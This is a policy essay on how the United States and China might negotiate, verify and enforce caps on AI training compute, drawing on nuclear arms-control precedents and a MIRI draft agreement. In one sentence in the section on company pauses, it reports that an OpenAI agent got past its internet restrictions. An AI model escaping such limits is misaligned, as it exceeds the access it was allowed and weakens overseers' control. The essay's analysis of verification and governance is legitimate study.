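Chip licences are the obvious American offer, but the past year has shown their limits. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half the number sold for use in the United States. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports because it wants its companies to use Chinese processors.

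In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported negligible deliveries. The first chips under Chinese import licences arrived in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, and on 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

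Bessent's complaint of a "paucity of orders", reported by The Straits Times, is misleading. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused to accept delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chinese companies have also ordered about 6 million of another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, worth about $70 billion, and expect to receive only about 1% of them in the coming months (The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*). The companies want American chips but their government limits how many they take, so an offer of more H200 licences would appeal more to companies such as Alibaba than to Beijing.

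It would also work against the cap, because a follower with more chips can break out of the cap faster. The chips in Hong Kong alone would add about a third to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China.

Rented computing power is a better bargaining tool, and the rule of 16 November 2026 gave Washington much more control over it. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China, or in 21 other restricted countries, access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one under this limit. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for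 some American companies. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) adds that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users.

This matters a great deal to Chinese developers, who rent more than a third of their computing power abroad, by ChinaTalk's estimate. It is also the opposite of a conciliatory first step. Washington issued the rule on the day Trump left to meet Xi, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often takes punitive action on technology before such meetings.

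Washington could still bargain with the rule. At the rate MIRI uses, 750 H100s would take 21 years to reach a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Washington could license much larger sites for Chinese customers if the operators accepted checks on what the chips were computing. It could cut off access later, no hardware would enter China, and the monitors would be tested in a third country where neither government keeps its military secrets. Beijing might reasonably object that it was being asked to accept inspections in return for access its companies had without them until November.

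A halt to new data centres would be easier to see. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that the two countries limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add. One gigawatt can power about 800,000 H100s, at 1.25 kilowatts each including cooling. Equal limits in gigawatts would favour the United States, though, because Huawei's chips do only about half as much computing per megawatt as H100s, judging by the Inner Mongolia site.

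The smallest concessions would be notice of training runs and a visit to one large site in each country. AI Frontiers proposes letting inspectors question employees and examine the hardware, but a first visit could be limited to counting chips at a site that satellites have already found. The two governments could also exchange methods for testing models. The Carnegie researchers think both would gain, because the next advance in safety testing could come from either country. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that such cooperation also has risks, which governments should weigh case by case.

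### Osgood's answer, and how it fared

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a method for starting such an exchange in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One government announces a series of small steps to reduce tension and says when it will take them. It invites the other side to reciprocate, but takes the first steps on schedule whether or not the other side does. It chooses steps that the other side can check, and keeps enough weapons to defend itself throughout. If the other side reciprocates, the next step is larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first government retaliates just enough to restore the balance and then tries again.

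Osgood wanted one government to accept a few small losses to find out whether the other would respond. If both governments only matched each other's moves, a race between them would never end.

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming Voice of America. The two governments agreed on a hotline on 20 June and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this period "the Kennedy experiment" and saw it as support for unilateral first steps.

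Kennedy's pause in atmospheric testing was a fairly easy case for moving first. Khrushchev had agreed to the treaty talks before Kennedy spoke, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October. The United States had just finished a large series of atmospheric tests, so it gave up little by pausing. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. The case suggests that a first step can speed up an agreement that both sides already want. It is weaker evidence on whether a first step can make a reluctant government want one.

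The 1991 exchange was larger and even faster. On 27 September George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar withdrawals and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty.

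Bush was giving up weapons that had lost much of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved. He also had an urgent reason to act, because a failed coup in August had raised doubts about who would control the Soviet arsenal. This shared fear of losing control is the closest parallel to AI in these cases. But neither side agreed to inspections, American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised, and outsiders still can't count Russia's short-range weapons with confidence. An unverified promise about training would be even weaker, because a hidden cluster leaves fewer traces than a warhead depot.

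GRIT has also failed. Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing and did, and Moscow resumed in February 1987. The one useful result came from outside government in 1986, when an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The arrangement showed that Moscow might accept monitors on its territory.

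These cases fit the two payoff rankings fairly well. The first step worked when the other government already preferred mutual restraint, and had no effect when it preferred to carry on. GRIT is therefore a reasonable way to find out which game the two governments are in, provided the opening step gives up little. If the United States halted frontier training and waited 18 months for an answer, as Gorbachev did, it would lose its lead in half that time.

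### What Iran received for each step

The nuclear deal with Iran was more cautious, in that neither side had to give much before it got something back. Under an interim agreement that began in January 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% and started diluting or converting its existing stock. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in eight instalments over six months. Two instalments depended on how much uranium it had diluted.

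The full deal of 2015 swapped most of Iran's nuclear cuts for sanctions relief on a single day in January 2016. The swap was fair that day but less fair afterwards, because Iran couldn't quickly replace its uranium or the disabled reactor core, while an American president could restore sanctions with a signature.

Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for another year. From May 2019 it broke them one at a time, saying it would reverse each breach if it got its sanctions relief back. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month.

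The deal also had a "snapback" provision. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no country could protect Iran from the sanctions by vetoing them. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as illegal.

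Snapback gave the other powers a way to punish Iran, but Iran had no equivalent against the United States, which had left first. China would notice this. If it destroyed chips in return for export licences, a new US administration could cancel the licences and China would have neither. Exchanging steps that take about the same time to undo would be safer. For example, China could switch chips off under seal while the United States suspended a restriction, and both could reverse their steps within weeks. But sealed chips make a breakout easier than scrapped ones do, so the parties would have to make permanent reductions later.

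### Whether the companies have already gone first

Some American companies slowed down in 2026. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that in August it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It announced a broader pause in September, after one of its agents got past its internet restrictions. Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks. Both companies were responding to accidents, and neither asked China for anything in return.

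No foreign government could have verified them, since satellites can't tell training from inference. Two weeks is also too short for anyone outside the company to notice a gap in its releases.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further towards a commitment that others could check. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with roughly the same access as an employee, and he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies. OpenAI promised to follow. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. By November, Anthropic had started working with some outside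 evaluators.

This could give the American public good evidence about a slowdown. It would give Beijing very little, because the evaluators he names are American, and Chinese officials would have no way to check their reports. A partial solution, modeled on the seismometers of 1986, could be for an American and a Chinese institute to agree on what evaluators should record, then each do the work in its own country while a few visitors from the other watch. Companies would resist letting those visitors near their code, and export law might forbid it.

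As an opening move towards China, the essay breaks Osgood's most basic rule, that the first step should show an intention to reduce tension. Amodei combined his call to slow down with a call for tighter chip controls and action against distillation by Chinese companies. He wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down. He did think agreements with China were possible, the easiest being a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, followed by testing before release and then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and again supported "holding the line on export controls". Nothing in either essay would reward China for slowing down.

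Some Chinese commentators suspect that AI companies calling for a slowdown are serving their own interests. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Both remarks come from Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state outlet's reprint of a Chinese state newspaper, so they are a selected sample of Chinese opinion. But some Americans share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down. The blogger thezvi,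 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also encourages its rivals to race.

No Chinese developer appears to have answered with a pause of its own. Chinese companies released 16 models in one month after the warnings, according to Nikkei Asia's count in NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. They had probably trained many of these before the warnings, so the number is better evidence of their willingness to release models than of the pace of training. A DeepSeek engineer rejected the idea of pacing and said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

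### Pressures at home

An American president who offered chips to China would have trouble with Congress. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to rented computing power, and senators want the right to review licences for advanced chips. The scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, has made any loosening of controls more awkward. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, ETV Bharat reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). However, one of the Senate proposals would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, which could help a cap because a cap needs that kind of register.

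Beijing has its own hawks. In September China's minister of state security accused some countries of using talk of national security to keep others from advanced technology (The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report). Chinese developers would also find a training pause very hard to explain to their investors, because they need to keep growing to justify the money they have raised. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) puts the combined annual revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's founder reportedly hopes to spend its first 50 billion yuan of outside funding, roughly $7 billion, within six months.

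Modest steps have some support in both the United States and China. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September summit that the two countries could create the time that safety work needs. China Daily, in the same editorial that attacked the American executives, said the two should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

A first step that both governments could defend at home would therefore not require either to give up chips or revenue. The United States might announce that it will notify China of its next two training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and then do so whether or not China replies. China could respond by giving notice of its own runs and inviting the United States to count the chips at one Chinese data centre. The United States could then invite China to do the same at an American data centre, and license one large overseas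 site where Chinese companies rent chips under monitoring. If China never responded, the United States would have revealed the size and timing of two runs and learned a little about which strategic game the two countries were in.

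## Setting up the bodies that monitor and decide

If the United States declares a training run, someone has to receive the declaration, check it and decide what to do if it is false. A full agreement would create six jobs: receiving declarations, inspecting sites, analysing the data, settling disputes, changing the thresholds, and deciding whether a party has broken the rules. Governments can leave inspection and analysis to engineers, but they rarely give up control over the last job, because finding a violation can lead to sanctions or worse.

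| Job | Bilateral commission | Joint agency of two rivals | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving declarations | Each government sends them to the other | Mixed secretariat | Agency's own staff |
| Inspecting | Each side's officials visit the other | Nationals of each country visit the other's sites for the agency | International civil servants |
| Analysing data | Each side separately | Mixed secretariat | Agency's analysts |
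| Settling disputes | Private talks | Governing body with equal numbers | Board of member states, by vote |
| Changing thresholds | Both must agree | Both must agree | Board, within limits set by treaty |
| Finding a breach | Each side judges for itself | Governing body reports to both governments | Board, then the UN Security Council |

### Two governments inspecting each other

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle complaints about their first nuclear arms limits. Officials met in private in Geneva at least twice a year, and both sides had to agree on any result. The commission handled small problems well. When Moscow complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, the United States altered the shelters and later stopped using them. But the commission did badly with a large problem that arose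 in 1983, when American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the missile-defence treaty didn't allow it. Moscow claimed the radar tracked spacecraft and admitted the breach only in 1989.

New START, the last American-Russian nuclear arms treaty, had a similar commission. It could change technical procedures without a treaty amendment, as long as the changes didn't affect either side's substantive rights. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged more than 25,000 notices through permanently staffed centres. But Russia called off the commission's session in November 2022, and three months later it suspended its participation in the treaty.

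The number of inspections is a political choice. In early 1963, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a full nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a seismologist's calculation.

A bilateral commission would suit the early steps of an AI agreement, because two governments could set one up quickly and keep its discussions secret. It could even oversee the inspections that AI Frontiers proposes inside AI companies. But it couldn't bind Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent chips, or the Netherlands, where ASML is based. And if its two members disagreed about a fact, nobody else could settle the dispute.

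### What Argentina and Brazil built

Argentina and Brazil both developed uranium enrichment in secret under military rule. After civilian governments took over in the 1980s, their presidents visited each other's sensitive plants. In November 1990 the two countries announced a common accounting system for nuclear material and began inspecting each other, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They created a permanent body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in July 1991.

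ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how the agency works. A commission of four, two from each country, sets policy. The secretariat has six Argentines and six Brazilians, and its top two officials swap posts every year. The inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries rather than on ABACC's permanent staff. ABACC calls them in for particular missions, sending Argentines to Brazilian sites and Brazilians to Argentine ones. In 2024 they made 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check the design of facilities. This work took 543 inspector-days for about 75 facilities.

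The IAEA provides an outside check. In December 1991 it signed an agreement with Argentina, Brazil and ABACC that took effect in March 1994, and the two agencies now inspect jointly and share cameras. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, has treated this agreement as politically equivalent to the IAEA's stronger inspection rules since 2011. The arrangement still works, and ABACC trained ten new Argentine inspectors in October 2026 and hosted a liaison meeting with the IAEA in November.

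ABACC is probably the best evidence that former rivals can run an inspectorate together, but it had an easier task. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had built a bomb, and both governments had largely decided not to before ABACC existed. Its use of part-time inspectors would also be awkward to copy, because few people outside the AI companies understand frontier training well, and Google would not want an Alibaba engineer in its data centres.

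The workload would be much larger too. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Two residents at each of 100 large data centres would be only 200 people, but working 220 days a year they would provide 44,000 inspector-days, about 80 times ABACC's effort in 2024.

### The IAEA as a model

The IAEA has its own inspectors, laboratories and analysts. Its 35-member Board of Governors can find a state in breach by majority vote, so the accused state can't block the finding on its own. The Board then reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

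The process can be slow even when it works. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December. In 2011 the Board reported Syria for its suspected reactor, but the Council took no action.

Money is a smaller obstacle. The IAEA has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year and spends more than a third of it on inspections. The same money would buy roughly 5,000 H100s at MIRI's 2025 price.

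Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, wants the United Nations to take on a similar role in AI. He points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and asks why the safety testing available to Britain and the United States should not be available to every country. This is a good argument for including other countries, but the IAEA has never had to do what a compute cap would require. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, which let the agency inspect only the civilian sites they choose. Both also have a veto in the Security Council. The IAEA is therefore strongest against the states that would matter least to a compute cap. It also took time to build, opening in 1957 but not introducing its standard agreement for inspecting a country's whole nuclear programme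 until the early 1970s.

An international body could own the most advanced AI projects instead of inspecting them. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that such a monopoly should be reconsidered because it would need less intrusive monitoring, though it might reduce national sovereignty. American officials proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Washington and Beijing would probably find international ownership even harder to accept than inspectors.

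### MIRI's Executive Council and technical body

Scher and colleagues combine parts of all three designs. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, makes policy by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body sits below the council, and its Director-General serves a four-year term, with a second term possible. The body's seven divisions cover chip tracking, chip use, research controls, incoming intelligence, technical reviews, administration and legal compliance.

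| Decision | Who starts it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Change a definition or inspection method | Director-General | Stands unless a Council member vetoes it |
| Change a threshold in an emergency | Director-General | Takes effect at once; lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it |
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | Any party, or the Council itself | Consensus of the Council |
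| Find a breach | Any party can raise a concern | Consensus of the Council |
| Amend the agreement | Council | Consensus of the Council; other parties get no vote |
| Appoint the Director-General; set the budget | Council | Consensus of the Council |

The technical body gives the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered, and each country also runs its own verification effort. Scher and colleagues think neither power would accept anyone else's analysis in place of its own, which seems right. This arrangement also means that both governments would still be informed if the Council deadlocked.

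Every three years the Council would invite all parties to review how the agreement is working. The draft assumes that progress in algorithms triples what a given amount of compute can do each year, so the same compute could do 27 times as much by the first review. The draft acknowledges that the interval may need to be shorter.

### How the Council could deadlock

The most serious weakness is that an accused Council member can vote on its own case. If China suspected a site in Texas, the United States could refuse the inspection and then block a finding of breach. The draft says that it modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention works the other way round. There, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. (No state has ever requested one, so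 even this better rule is untested.)

If a two-member council excluded the accused state, the accuser would be the only judge. A separate five-member panel could avoid this. The United States and China would each name two other states, and those four would choose the fifth. The panel would rule only on whether an inspection goes ahead and what the facts are, so each power would risk losing a vote on those questions but keep its control over thresholds and penalties.

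Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory, compared with the three or seven proposed in the 1963 test-ban talks. But if a state hid one data centre among 100 equally suspicious buildings, 20 random visits would have only a 20% chance of finding it. The draft agreement also lets the inspected party approve the inspectors, so the parties would need to agree on a list of names in advance.

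Disputes over appointments and budgets can also cause deadlock. The United States blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body from 2017, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear cases. A state could block the appointment of a Director-General in the same way. A simple precaution would be to keep the incumbent in office and the budget at its last level until the Council agreed on a change.

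Other states would have little say. The Council may invite some of them to its debates, and any party may suggest an amendment, but the Council doesn't have to adopt it. Two other governments could change the Netherlands' obligations on ASML's exports. Before signing, the Netherlands would probably want the right to vote on such changes. Adding members to the Council would help, but the draft would give each one a veto, making deadlock more likely.

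Taiwan could have a different status. It has no vote in the IAEA but accepts the agency's inspections through an arrangement that also includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips, which would open TSMC's factories to inspectors without requiring Beijing to recognise Taiwan as a state.

### Who would inspect at home

Each government would need domestic agencies to keep the register, license large training runs and take foreign inspectors to private sites. In the United States, the Commerce Department is the obvious place to start because it already licenses chip exports and hosts international inspectors at commercial chemical plants. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests AI models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has experience protecting secrets during inspections.

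The legal powers are much weaker. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own employees. Anthropic concluded it had to switch both models off for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Export law allowed this because it covers transfers to foreigners, but it doesn't obviously cover a training run in Texas whose results stay with Americans.

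Washington's other tools were mostly voluntary. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* says the administration's executive order on AI set up voluntary reviews before models are released. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that two representatives were circulating a draft Great American AI Act the same week, and that OpenAI published its own proposed federal framework. President Biden had required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and very large computing clusters, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

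To carry out a compute cap, Congress would have to give an agency four powers:

- to require owners to register their chips
- to refuse or stop a training run inside the United States
- to bring foreign inspectors onto private property
- to let those inspectors see controlled technology, since showing it to a Chinese official can legally count as an export

The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the government to get a warrant if an owner refuses entry, and it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Chinese negotiators would ask about a clause like the second one in a US law implementing compute limits.

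Rasser proposes a new AI security review agency, created by law, with emergency powers and safeguards against industry influence. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to build its ability to understand automated AI research but warn against creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. Both concerns are reasonable. An agency that counted chips and large training runs would have less room for favouritism than one that decided which models were safe, so the parties should probably keep the two jobs separate.

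China already has several agencies that could share the work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses data-centre operators and handles international inspections of chemical plants. The National Development and Reform Commission reviews large projects and their energy use, and the Cyberspace Administration registers AI models. The main legal obstacles are secrecy rules. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official permission, and letting a foreign inspector copy a server log could raise similar problems. China could change its rules faster than the United States could, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether every ministry was following them.

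### A treaty or an executive agreement

The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it, which means 67 votes if all 100 are present. New START passed by 71 to 26 in 2010. The treaty banning all nuclear tests failed in 1999 with only 48 votes in favor.

The president could instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary majorities. Nixon did this in 1972 for the SALT I freeze on missile launchers. Congress agreed, but it urged him to seek a later treaty that would not leave the United States with smaller forces than the Soviet Union. Congress could make a similar demand if a chip cap let China catch up.

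The president could also make the agreement alone, as Obama did with the 2015 Iran deal, but this would be a poor choice for a real cap. A 1961 law bars the president from agreeing to significant limits on American armaments without a treaty or approval from Congress. It's unclear whether a data centre counts as an armament, but a company facing a shutdown would surely ask a court to decide. Acting alone, the president also couldn't create the missing domestic powers, so Congress would still have to pass a law.

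The choice between a treaty and a law matters less than it seems. A treaty needs about 67 votes in the Senate, while an ordinary bill usually needs 60 to overcome a filibuster but must also pass the House. A treaty isn't much more durable either, since George W. Bush withdrew from the missile-defence treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. A law on registration and inspection would be harder for one president to undo. The United States could reasonably use a presidential agreement for notices and trial visits, then ask Congress to approve the cap and the domestic powers together.

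China's process would be simpler. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it would be very unlikely to reject one that the leadership had signed.

### What the AI security institutes could do now

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. They can't force a company to open a data centre to inspectors, and testing a model is different from accounting for chips. But they could begin much of the preparation without a new law or an agreement with China.

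They could start by testing monitors against hidden training runs on government-owned clusters. They could also train inspectors and publish a standard form for declaring training runs, so that all companies counted FLOP the same way. Scher and Thiergart note that many verification methods would also work for domestic regulation, so this work would still be useful if the talks with China failed.

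Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began similar work in 2007 on how inspectors could confirm that a nuclear warhead had been dismantled without learning its design. In their first full exercise, Norway played the nuclear state and Britain sent the inspectors. American and British institutes could swap roles in the same way at a data centre. Two allies wouldn't test each other's defences against spying very hard, so a later exercise should include the China AI Safety and Development Association, their closest Chinese counterpart, perhaps at a site in Singapore.

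### From a power reading to a finding

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force and utilities report large electricity users to the technical body every month. One report shows that a building in Ohio, listed as a cold-storage warehouse, has begun to draw a steady 20 megawatts, about what 16,000 H100s need with cooling. The table includes assumed deadlines where the draft sets none.

| Day | What happens | Time allowed |
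|---|---|---|
| 0 | The electricity report arrives | Monthly reports (assumed) |
| 2 | The technical body checks satellite images and shares the result; China sends the United States a formal concern | 2 days (assumed) |
| 3½ | The United States acknowledges it | 36 hours (MIRI draft) |
| 7 | The United States replies that the owner mines cryptocurrency | 5 days from notification (MIRI draft) |
| 10 | China isn't satisfied, and the Council approves an inspection | 3 days (assumed) |
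| 11 | Inspectors enter | 24 hours (MIRI draft) |
| 13 | They report 16,000 AI chips that are not on the register | 2 days (assumed) |
| 18 | The United States responds to the report | 5 days (assumed) |
| 25 | The Council finds a breach | 7 days (assumed) |

While the inspectors wait to enter, officials can watch the site and search any vehicle that leaves. The owner couldn't remove 2,000 eight-chip servers unnoticed in a day, but could wipe the files in minutes. But the inspectors don't need to prove that anyone trained a model, because keeping that many undeclared chips is already a breach. The finding should also specify whether Washington hid the site or the owner deceived Washington, since China's response should depend on that.

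If the site started up a month before the report arrived, it could have run for 55 days by the time of the finding. At MIRI's rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, it could have performed 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 15% of a cap of 5 × 10²⁶. It would have broken a cap of 10²⁴ in its first 17 hours.

The case could easily stall on day 10, because the inspection needs American consent and the draft gives the Council no deadline. It could stall again on day 11 if the owner refused entry and the government had to go to a judge. The parties could make delay less attractive by agreeing to cut power to a disputed building on day 7 and keep it off until the inspectors report. If the building turned out to be a cryptocurrency mine, the owner would have lost six days' income, which a common fund could repay.

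## Responding to breaches, outside states and withdrawal

If the Executive Council found that the warehouse in Ohio held 16,000 undeclared AI chips, China would have to decide how to respond. Most penalties that work on small countries would have little effect on the United States. The United States would have much the same problem in responding to China if the warehouse were in Sichuan.

### From a question to the use of force

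Under the MIRI draft, the Council can punish a breach by imposing extra monitoring, making the offender give up hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending sabotage or force. But the United States or China could veto any penalty against itself, so the other could only respond alone or with allies. The speeds in the table are rough judgements, apart from the two deadlines in the draft.

| Response | Who can use it against the United States or China | Speed | Main risk |
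|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Any party | 5 days for an answer (MIRI draft) | Warns a cheat to hide the evidence |
| Challenge inspection | Any party can ask, but the accused can veto | 24 hours after approval (MIRI draft) | Refusal; exposure of secrets |
| Suspending matching limits | The other power, alone | Days to announce, months to train a model | A renewed race |
| Cutting off chips or materials | The United States and its suppliers against China; China through its minerals | Months to years | Retaliation; a faster push for self-sufficiency |
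| Economic sanctions | Each power and its allies | Weeks to impose, years to work | Losses at home; counter-sanctions |
| Sabotage | Either power | Hours or days, after long preparation | Retaliation, perhaps against the wrong country |
| Military force | Either power, in principle | Hours | War between nuclear powers |

The first two steps are mainly meant to distinguish mistakes from cheating. The five-day deadline is half the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long.

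The economic penalties are slow. An embargo stops new chips, but existing ones would keep running for several years. China turned down most of the H200s it could have had, which suggests that it would tolerate an embargo for some time. American and Chinese vetoes in the Security Council rule out UN sanctions. Even an automatic mechanism like the one that restored sanctions on Iran would require other governments to cut trade with one of the world's two largest economies.

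### Why the main penalty is a restart

If one side breaks the cap, the other can stop observing it without anyone's permission. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party suspend a two-country treaty, wholly or partly, after a serious breach by the other. In Gan's model, the only deterrent to cheating is knowing that the rival will start training again.

Finke assumes that the parties can't switch off each other's chips and concludes that reputation would be their main reason to comply. That probably underrates the fear of restarting the race. A government that accepted a cap because it feared a race would lose that protection if its breach led the others to abandon their caps.

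The threat to restart the race is stronger coming from the United States than from China, though, because the United States has far more chips. It would also do little to deter small breaches, because nobody would believe that a government would resume a dangerous race over one undeclared warehouse.

World Trade Organization rules offer a more proportionate model. A member that wins a case can suspend trade concessions, but only up to the value of the harm it suffered. Suppose an American company secretly trained a model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP under a cap of 5 × 10²⁶. China could receive the right to one declared run of the same size, which would take 100,000 H100-equivalents about three months at MIRI's rate. But that would leave two models above the cap. Governments that mainly fear losing control of AI would do better to make the violator seal twice as many chips as it had used, for a year,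 under inspection. The violator would have to cooperate, and it might do so because the alternative would be a full restart.

### MIRI's "Protective Actions"

Article XII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also lets any party take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The target can be a party, a country that never signed, or a private group. Permitted actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware.

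The draft attaches several conditions:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council come first.
- The acting state must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to seize territory or resources or to change a government.
- It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, at the start or as soon as security allows.
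- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, inspectors verify that the chips are destroyed or surrendered, or the acting state itself decides that the threat is over.
- Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The Council reviews each one afterwards and can penalise misuse.

The clause would not clearly cover the Ohio case. Undeclared chips are a breach, but China would also need evidence that the owner was trying to build superintelligence, and the owner could have wiped the files.

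The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack that has occurred. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The draft's promise not to retaliate would partly answer this objection between parties, but it would not bind countries that had not signed.

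Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider such attacks anyway, and that it is safer to spell out the limits. That is a fair defence of most of the conditions, but it doesn't make the promise not to retaliate believable. An American president could hardly accept a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Ohio just because it stayed within the treaty's limits.

### Deterrence by sabotage

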